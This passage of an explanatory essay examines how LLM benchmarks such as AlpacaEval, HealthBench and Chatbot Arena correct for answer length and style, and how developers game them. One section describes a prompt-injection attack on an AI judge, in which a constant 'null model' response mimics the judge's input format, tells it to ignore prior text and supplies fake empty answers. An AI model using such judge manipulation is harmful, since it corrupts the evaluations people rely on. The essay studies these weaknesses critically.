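The Arena scores in this test had no correction for length, because LMSYS introduced style control later. If voters also favour long answers, a corrected score that matched their votes perfectly would have to keep some of that preference. Removing the whole effect of length can still improve the match if length affects the AI judge's choices much more than people's.

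For example, suppose 500 extra characters add 10 points to a model's score from the AI judge and 3 points to its score from human voters. The raw score then overstates a long-winded model by 7 points relative to the votes. The length-controlled score removes all 10 points, so it understates the model by 3, and agreement with the votes improves. If the extra characters added 6 points with voters, the error would be 4 points before correction and 6 after, so agreement would get worse. In this simplified case, full correction helps only if length affects the judge's score more than twice as much as the voters'.

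So the higher correlation is moderately good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length compared with people, but much weaker evidence that the corrected scores measure substance. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and concede that its voters may focus on surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Rankings that agree perfectly with those voters could therefore reproduce all their errors.

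### Truncated answers

Correcting for length gives developers a new way to cheat. A developer can keep the answers that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. Because the model then wins when its answers are about as long as the baseline's and loses when they are much shorter, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would nearly always win at equal length.

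Developers can't decline an instruction the way a New York surgeon could decline a patient, but they can get close to the same effect by truncating the answer if the length adjustment then discounts the failure.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the simplest version of the correction raised to 25.9%. To counter this, they regularise the regression by penalising large values of φ. The regression then attributes losses to the model's weakness first, and only what is left over to length. This reduced the score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated. Even without the penalty, truncation would not have raised GPT-4's score here, because the complete answers of every GPT-4 version in their results scored at least 30% with length control.

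"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares the length-controlled win rate with two previously proposed methods. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation in scores across the three requests | Points gained by truncation |
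|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate is a simple form of direct standardisation, and it has the same weakness the method had in hospitals. Each group counts for half of the score even if it contains only a few answers. A cheat who truncates almost every answer can leave a few excellent ones in the "longer" group and earn nearly all of that group's half of the score.

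### Constant answers

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, fooled the judge more thoroughly with "null models", programs that return the same text for every instruction. Simple appeals such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of the time. The successful text imitated the format in which the judge receives the two answers. It contained a command to ignore what came before, then a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. The judge treated these as the real answers, and Zheng and colleagues had arranged the labels so that its verdict would favour the null model whichever model's answer came first.

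This text had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues raised the rate to 86.5% by adding a string of near-gibberish, which they found by random search on a different, public set of instructions. The best verified real model on the leaderboard had a rate of 57.5%. Human judges would presumably never have preferred the null model's output, since it didn't answer any of the questions.

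Length control did not cause most of this failure, because the raw win rate was already 76.9%. But the correction added almost 10 points. The constant text was short, so the regression adjusted the null model's win rate upward. A length adjustment can correct only for errors that vary with length, and it may make the result worse when a judge errs for another reason.

The same attack scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts and uses the same judge. The best real model scored 82.6%. Arena-Hard's developers also offer style control, and Dubois and colleagues had suggested extending their regression to other biases in the same way. Zheng and colleagues reported Arena-Hard's plain win rate and didn't test the style-controlled version, but counting headers and lists wouldn't reveal that an answer ignores the question.

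### Length-adjusted HealthBench

OpenAI now adjusts for length on a different kind of test. HealthBench gives a model conversations about health, and an AI judge marks each reply against a list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of comparing it with another answer. HealthBench Professional, a newer version, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and doctors wrote the criteria for each case.

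A longer reply has more opportunities to meet a criterion, so it can score higher even if the judge has no preference for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for reporting adjusted scores, while noting that longer answers may really be better when they add valuable information. The formula is:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

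The penalty k is 2.99 points for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for a difficult subset called HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

OpenAI estimated k by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. This is better evidence about the effect of length than AlpacaEval had, because the experimenters changed the length themselves. But a model set to be more verbose adds useful facts as well as padding, and k includes the average benefit of both. A developer can therefore raise a model's adjusted score by making its answers longer only if the extra text adds more points than extra text from OpenAI's models does on average.

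The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with those that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| | Average length, HealthBench | Raw score | Adjusted score | Raw score, Professional | Adjusted score, Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
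| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. The adjustment moves GPT-6 Astra from fifth to first. Its lead over GPT-5 depends on the size of the penalty, k, because the two would tie if k were 2.71 instead of 2.99. The system cards give no margin of error for k, so a reader can't tell whether this 9% difference is within it.

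On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, the seven models rank in the same order before and after adjustment. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench for comparing the strongest models. It believes the original is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and it found that gains on HealthBench Professional better predicted gains on its internal tests.

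Other developers have begun to use the adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers responded to the penalty by telling the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000. This cut its average reply from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which would add about 4.7 points to the adjusted score if the raw score didn't change. OpenAI says it doesn't describe the penalty to its own models in their prompts. Still, the penalty is supposed to encourage shorter replies, and these harm users only if they omit something important. The MDIA developers had some reason to worry about this, since their system's replies under 2,000 characters had scored worst on the rubrics.

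The adjustment can also change which training method looks best. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers compared two ways of rewarding it during training. In one, a judge marked every criterion separately and the reward was the sum of the marks. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

| | Criteria marked separately | Single overall score |
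|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Marking the criteria separately gave higher raw scores than using a single overall score, but lower adjusted scores, on both measures, because it made the answers about twice as long. The developers chose the single overall score. They suggest that a judge giving one score stops rewarding additions once they no longer affect its overall assessment, whereas adding up separate marks rewards every extra criterion an answer meets. Even so, the finished model leads its competitors on HealthBench Hard in raw scores, and the order changes after adjustment.

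The adjusted score of 3.82 is probably too harsh. By OpenAI's formula, it implies replies averaging about 8,700 characters, roughly twice the longest average for any OpenAI model in the table. A penalty estimated on shorter replies may not apply at that length. OpenAI also estimated the penalty from its own models, so applying it to other developers' models risks the constant risk fallacy. AlpacaEval reduced that risk by fitting a separate length effect for each model. The formula is also a straight line. Taken literally, it would give an empty reply 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, about four times the adjusted score of the long replies. A curve that levels off, as AlpacaEval's does, would limit the errors for both very long and very short replies.

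## Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS applied a correction called style control to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, similar to the one AlpacaEval had applied to an AI judge's verdicts. Users had been asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributes these rankings partly to the length and formatting of the models' replies.

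### The extra terms in the regression

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each way in which the two answers differ in style:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each g is a weight that the computer estimates together with the strengths. If voters tend to choose the longer answer, g₁ is positive, and a model that writes long answers gets a lower strength estimate because length accounts for some of its wins.

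The calculation of each z starts with a ratio. For length it is:

(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the total length because the same difference can be trivial between long answers but large between short ones. A difference of 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The ratio can't exceed 1, so extra length matters less once one answer is much longer than the other, as in AlpacaEval's formula. LMSYS then standardises the ratios so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

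Style control estimates the weight for length mostly from how results between the same two models change when the gap in length is larger or smaller than usual for them. As in AlpacaEval's regression, a good model that usually writes long answers therefore can't by itself produce a large weight for length. But style control fits one weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. A model whose long answers are padding therefore loses as many points per unit of length as one whose long answers are useful.

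LMSYS published the weights from three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

The weights are on the same log-odds scale as the strengths, so multiplying by 173.7 converts them to rating points. One unit of length is worth 0.249 × 173.7, or about 43 points, which gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning when the models are otherwise equal. A later regression, from April 2025, gave length a weight of 0.238, or about 41 points, which also works out to a 56% chance. One unit of lists is worth only 5 points.

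In the earlier example, model A won 60% of its battles against model B, which gave it a 70-point lead. If A's answers were typically one unit longer than B's, style control would attribute 43 of those points to length. A would then lead by 27 points, which corresponds to a 54% chance of winning when the answers are equally long. If A's answers were typically two units longer, A would trail by 16 points.

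The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then includes some of the effect of length.

### Which models moved

The table shows some of the ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features. Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them. "Hard prompts" are a more demanding subset of what users typed.

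| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two "mini" models fell the most, which fits the suspicion that small models had been winning votes through presentation. OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model stayed first throughout. LMSYS also listed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change.

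A model's rank can depend on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length and to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, so the model had probably lost more votes because of its plain layout than because of its brevity. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th with the length control alone, fell to 13th with the formatting control alone, and stayed 10th with both.

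### Shared causes and the promised trials

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length and quality might have common causes. It gave the example of a question that needs reasoning, where a model that works through the steps will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. When voters reward the correct answer, the regression attributes part of the win to length.

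LMSYS called length a confounder, as Dubois and colleagues had, and added that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". But even if everyone agreed that length itself should not affect rankings, comparing answers that also differ in their reasoning can't show how length alone affects votes.

LMSYS said it was looking forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting to get a better estimate. Researchers would choose at random which answers were longer, so length would no longer correlate with better reasoning.

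There is no public sign that these trials took place. Arena's changelog, which records changes to the leaderboard's method since July 2025, listed none up to 26 October 2026. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) still lists the trials as future work in the copy on Arena's website. Arena may have run trials privately, but the published case for style control rests on the same kind of evidence as it did in August 2024.

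### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. An experimental version that Meta had tuned for chat, different from the downloadable one, took second place on the leaderboard, by then called LMArena. With style control switched on, the experimental version ranked fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

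After complaints from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, had attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed that detail.

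LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, and it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The Decoder cautions that scores on the leaderboard were often very close, and that even Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference in scores may therefore have been smaller than a fall of 30 places suggests.

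Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, which left it far above the released one. The votes are consistent with two explanations. The experimental version may have pleased voters in ways that counts of tokens, headers, lists and bold passages don't capture, such as its tone. Or it may have given better answers, since tuning a model for chat can improve its content as well as its style.

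The experimental Maverick's popularity was probably not due to chance. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking software, includes a plain Bradley-Terry ranking of votes released in July 2025. Maverick still placed ninth in that ranking, which included newer models such as Grok 4.

LMArena responded by tightening its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy in force in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two differ, and also removes any listed model that becomes unavailable within 30 days. Companies can still tune their public models to win votes.

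### Emoji and tone

Later that month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that recent models seemed more emotional than older ones. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself. They then fitted one regression with all the features and another with only emoji and tone.

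| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

With these additions, xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 41 points per unit, compared with 5 for a very positive tone. Emoji had almost no effect of their own, so Maverick's emoji probably won it few votes. Chen and colleagues published no margins of error for the weights, and several may be indistinguishable from zero.

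They describe the effect of a positive tone as strong "even without formatting", but the weight for a very positive tone was about 50% larger when they left out length and formatting. One would expect this if cheerful answers also tend to be longer, because the weight for tone would then include some of the effect of length.

They also counted how often answers in each tone beat answers in the others. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. These are crude rates, like unadjusted death rates, because they don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If stronger models tended to write more positive answers, those answers would win more often even if tone had no effect.

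Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer a chatbot that does so wholeheartedly. The right tone therefore depends on the prompt, but the regression gives each tone a single weight. The aim was to separate a model's "intrinsic quality" from "stylistic embellishments", but when someone is frightened about a diagnosis, warmth is part of the quality of the reply.

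### The default view and the search leaderboard

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. It became the default in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper about a separate arena that uses the same rating method. The change must have come late in the month, because Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reproduces a leaderboard from 18 May that still lists models by their unadjusted scores, with the style-controlled rank in a second column.

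*RSI Arena* explains that, with style control, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes when the two answers don't differ in style. The leader's predicted win rate of 55% against the fifteenth model also assumes equal style. If the leader's answers are longer, it probably wins more often than that in practice. A reader who wants to know which model people prefer, style included, would need the score without style control.

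*RSI Arena* controls for the same four original features as Arena's style control, but not for emoji or tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for a competing leaderboard. Since May 2026, Arena has also used regression terms to correct for an answer's position on the screen and for the earlier conversation.

Arena made one exception, for its leaderboard of models that search the web. It launched the leaderboard on 6 August 2025 and switched the default view back to the plain Bradley-Terry model on 26 August. Arena explained, without giving figures, that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat and that it wanted to study the difference first. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog listed no return to style control for search.

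*RSI Arena* also keeps search battles separate, because answers built on search results and citations have a different style from ordinary chat. Length could plausibly have a different effect in the two settings. A long search answer may cite more sources, which a user can check, while a long chat answer may only repeat itself. Assuming that the effect is the same in both would be a version of the constant risk fallacy.

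The plain model isn't neutral either, because it is equivalent to setting every style weight to zero, so any votes that a search model wins through presentation count towards its score. Arena's exception may also matter for the main leaderboard. If the effect of length differs between search and chat, it may also differ between requests for code and requests for poems, and the leaderboard's single weight for length would then be too high for one and too low for the other.

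### Private testing

Meta had tried out other versions besides the experimental Maverick. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) recounts that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that LMArena let a few large developers test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. It also criticises unequal access to data from the site and the removal of models without notice.

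Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, reports that *The Leaderboard Illusion* had co-authors at Princeton, Stanford and Cohere Labs, which belongs to a company with models on the leaderboard. LMArena depends on the goodwill of the developers it ranks, and it later built a large business selling them evaluations. Its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, restates the paper's claims and disputes them one by one.

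| Claim, as LMArena restates it | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by more than 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
| Open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard | The share was 40.9% in April 2025, and the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Using Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard's AI judge and no human votes |
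| The same model can get substantially different scores | The scores were 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, so the intervals overlap |
| Large developers get preferential treatment | Any developer may test variants, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as developers such as xAI or OpenAI |

LMArena has a good case on the first claim. It says the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and a rough calculation gives a result much closer to LMArena's own figure. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors, or 12 to 13 points, too high. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, it would score about 22 points too high.

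But an error of 12 points is larger than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The 15-point difference between the two scores for one model may well be due to chance, as LMArena says, but a developer who can submit the same model twice and publish the higher score will gain from chance. With margins of error like these, the average gain is about 7 points.

The comparison with xAI and OpenAI on preferential treatment leaves out Meta, the developer with the 27 variants. Equal rules can also favour large companies, which can afford to train more variants. Testing before release is common, and LMArena itself has counted more than 300 such tests.

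LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is true if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. New votes will remove the part of a winning variant's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from pleasing voters. The experimental Maverick still ranked ninth in the votes released that July.

In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label it introduced in September 2025 is broader in one way, because it applies to any model that Arena first tested anonymously. A score stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't like, and Arena shares the results with them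 privately. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants were tested.

### Why a style regression can't correct for selection

Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model. Even with style control, the luckiest copy will score about 12 points too high. All the copies write in the same style, so the style terms can't account for its extra wins, and the regression attributes them to the model's strength.

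Correcting the score would require the results of the other 26 copies, or at least their number, and the published votes include neither. Similarly, New York's surgical registry had no record of the patients surgeons had turned away. The confidence interval doesn't help either, because it measures the uncertainty in a single test, not in the best of 27.

Style control can also change what developers select for. If the headline ranking is style-controlled, a developer will choose the variant with the highest style-controlled score. That score will tend to be inflated by luck, and the variant may also please voters in ways that the four features don't measure, perhaps by flattering them.

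Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many the developer could have tried with a published lead still being statistically significant. In their audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on tests with answer keys, the top model's lead divided by its standard error, or z, was 2.61. If the top two models were equally good, a single test would produce a lead that large about 0.45% of the time. With 11 tries, the chance is at most 11 × 0.45%, or about 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance. By this cautious method, the lead would remain significant with 11 hidden variants but not with 27.

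The method is cautious because it doesn't assume that the variants share any of their luck. Variants of one model often get the same questions right and wrong, and in the extreme case they would all get the same score, so choosing the best would gain nothing. Yang and Chen's formula for the chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m takes this into account:

P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

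G is the luck that the variants share, including the luck of the model they are compared with. ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For each value of G, the term raised to the power k is the probability that every variant's lead stays below m. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. The top model on the leaderboard would keep its claim after 27 tries only if ρ were at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 once they allow for further uncertainty.

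Nobody outside the company can measure ρ for its private variants, and it's hard to measure even for public ones. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on about 14,000 general knowledge questions and 1,300 maths problems. With all the questions pooled, the correlation was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each test equal weight, so most of the chance variation in a score comes from the shorter maths test, where the variants differed more. The correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when calculated as if whole subjects, rather than single questions, might have been different by chance. Yang and Chen therefore publish a curve for each claim, showing how many variants the claim can withstand at each value of ρ.

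Their audit also found that small leads were often a bigger problem than hidden testing. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested variants in private, so hidden variants could make a difference only to the other three.

These results come from fixed sets of questions. On Chatbot Arena, each variant gets different prompts and voters, so chance errors in the variants' scores are probably less correlated. The number of private tests is therefore likely to matter more there.

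Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of variants they tested and a record showing that they chose those variants before seeing any results. The alternative is to evaluate the winning variant again on new data, and Arena partly does this with its preliminary label. Their calculation doesn't cover developers who use the results of one test to build the next variant. Developers can do this on Arena, whose policy is to give them conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models.

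## The audit of France's Compar:IA arena

LMSYS had shown that style control changes a ranking, but not that the new ranking reflects ability better. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether it does, using votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA to the public in October 2024, partly to collect French-language data for training AI. Visitors compare two anonymous answers, as on Chatbot Arena. They had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) in *compar:IA*. Visitors don't need an account, and the site collects no information about their age, education or work. Schools and universities use it widely.

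In June 2026, Compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* described the ranking as a Bradley-Terry score that reflects users' preferences, not the accuracy of the answers. By late July the site was applying style control by default. Termignon and colleagues had already warned that voters might favour longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers even when the information was no better. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, so the audit isn't fully independent, but its code and its measurements of each answer are public.

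### What voters had seen

The audit covers 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor chose a winner. After 11.2% of these votes, the conversation continued. Zilinskas and colleagues reconstructed each pair of answers as it stood when the visitor voted, because headings and lists that appeared later could not have influenced the vote. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering.

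They then measured 13 features of each answer. Five describe formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), one is length, and seven describe the language (three readability formulas, two measures of sentence length and two of vocabulary). The regression has the same form as LMSYS's, with one term for each feature. But LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, and Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, so the two sets of weights aren't comparable.

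The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The last column is based on the 127,092 votes with all the measurements.

| Feature | Fitted alone | All five formatting features | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
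| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

These effects are modest on any single vote. A 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 54%, which is equivalent to 30 rating points. An 11% increase is equivalent to 18 points.

Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer, averaged over all such stretches. This average is almost unrelated to the answer's length, whereas the simpler share of different words in the whole answer falls as an answer gets longer, because common words recur. The link between variety and winning also held in several checks, at 11.7% when they left out function words such as "the" and "of", and 13.3% when they left out capitalised words, which are often names.

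Adjusting for vocabulary variety is questionable, however, because an answer that names the right tool, part and screw size will use more different words than one that repeats general advice. Zilinskas and colleagues accept that the measure may partly capture how specific an answer is. Adjusting for it therefore carries a greater risk of over-adjustment than adjusting for bold type.

### Why the features can't be separated

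The estimate for bold falls from 27% to 19% to 11% as other features enter the regression. Missing data don't explain the last drop, because the formatting-only estimate was 20.4% on the same 127,092 votes. The features tend to occur together (collinearity), so a regression that includes only bold also attributes to it the effects of the features that accompany it. LMSYS's regression did the same with lists when it left out length.

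Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 battles, the longer answer also has more bold, and it wins 570 of them, so its odds of winning are 1.5. We can't tell from these battles whether voters liked the length or the bold, because the same answer had more of both. Only the other 50 battles, in which the shorter answer has more bold, can separate the two effects. If the bolder answer wins 27 of these, the regression estimates that bold raises the odds of winning by 33% and length by 13%. If three of those 27 voters had chosen the longer answer instead, the estimates would be 18% for bold and 27% for length. Without length in the regression, the estimate for bold in the first case would be 48%, nearly the combined effect of both.

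*Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* describes the same problem in general terms. The more closely related the variables are, the more sensitive the weights are to small changes in the data. A large number of votes reduces this sensitivity, but it doesn't show which features belong in the regression, and the estimate for bold depends on that choice.

In the example, length and bold together increase the odds by 50% under both estimates, so a model whose answers are both long and heavily formatted would lose about the same number of points under either one. How that effect is divided between the two features matters more for an unusual model, such as one that writes short answers with a lot of bold.

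### Movement in the ranking

After adjustment for formatting alone, the ratings of the 116 models still had a correlation of 0.985 with the raw ratings, and the predicted winner changed in only 5.3% of battles. But some models moved many places in the ranking. Mistral Large 2512, from the French company Mistral, fell from 3rd to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

Both results are possible because the scores are close together. On Compar:IA's ranking of 16 June 2026, 29 points separated 7th place from 27th. If the site uses the usual 400-point scale, that is about the gain associated with one standard deviation more bold text in the formatting-only regression.

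Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose 34. Despite these large changes in rank, the full set of features hardly helped the regression identify the winners of individual battles. It was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% with formatting alone.

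The audit's margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow. They are calculated as if every battle were independent, but a class of thirty pupils may type similar prompts and discuss the answers, and the data don't identify users. Resampling whole weeks instead of single battles gave similar margins, though this doesn't fully solve the problem. The main estimates also hardly changed when Zilinskas and colleagues used only battles between randomly chosen models, leaving out pairs that users had picked.

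### Different tasks and longer conversations

Style control gives each feature a single weight, which appears from the French votes to fit some comparisons poorly. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by task and fitted the formatting regression to each group. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | 26.7%* | −1.0% |
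| Writing | 12,587 | 15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Programming | 9,749 | 28.1%* | 13.1%* |
| Summarising | 2,943 | 34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | 38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | 23.2%* |

Over all tasks, code blocks seemed to have almost no effect. But a one standard deviation increase in code blocks went with a score about 21 points higher in programming and about 11 points lower in writing. Adjusting both by the pooled estimate of about one point would therefore leave most of the advantage in programming and move writing scores in the wrong direction. This is the constant risk fallacy again, except that the effect varies between tasks instead of hospitals.

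The task results are rough. Prompts were sorted into tasks by French keywords whose accuracy on these data nobody had checked, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category. With so many estimates, a few will also appear significant by chance. The results by subject were more uniform. Bold had a positive estimate in all 14, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics, although the smaller subjects had wide margins of error.

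One standard deviation of extra length was also associated with 44.6% higher odds among answers below the median length, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This is consistent with voters noticing proportional differences in length, which was LMSYS's reason for dividing by the total.

The effect of bold text also varied with the number of turns in the conversation. In the 88.7% of battles where the voter had typed one message, extra bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, or about 46 rating points. After two or more messages, it was associated with 7.4% higher odds, or about 12 points. A comparable regression that ignores the number of turns gives bold a weight of 35 points, which is too small for single-message votes and nearly three times the estimate for the others. With length and language included, the effect of bold still fell from 15.8% in single-message battles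 to 3.1% in longer ones. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a change that could be due to chance.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headings influence readers who have little else to judge by, and matter less once readers have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. They present this as a hypothesis because users decide whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tasks or may have found the first answers hard to choose between.

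The way they counted may also contribute. They added up the bold phrases from every turn, so ten extra phrases could be spread over five replies, where a voter would notice them less than in one reply. But lists were counted the same way and had nearly the same effect in both groups (9.0% and 7.8%), so the counting method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The test against other benchmarks

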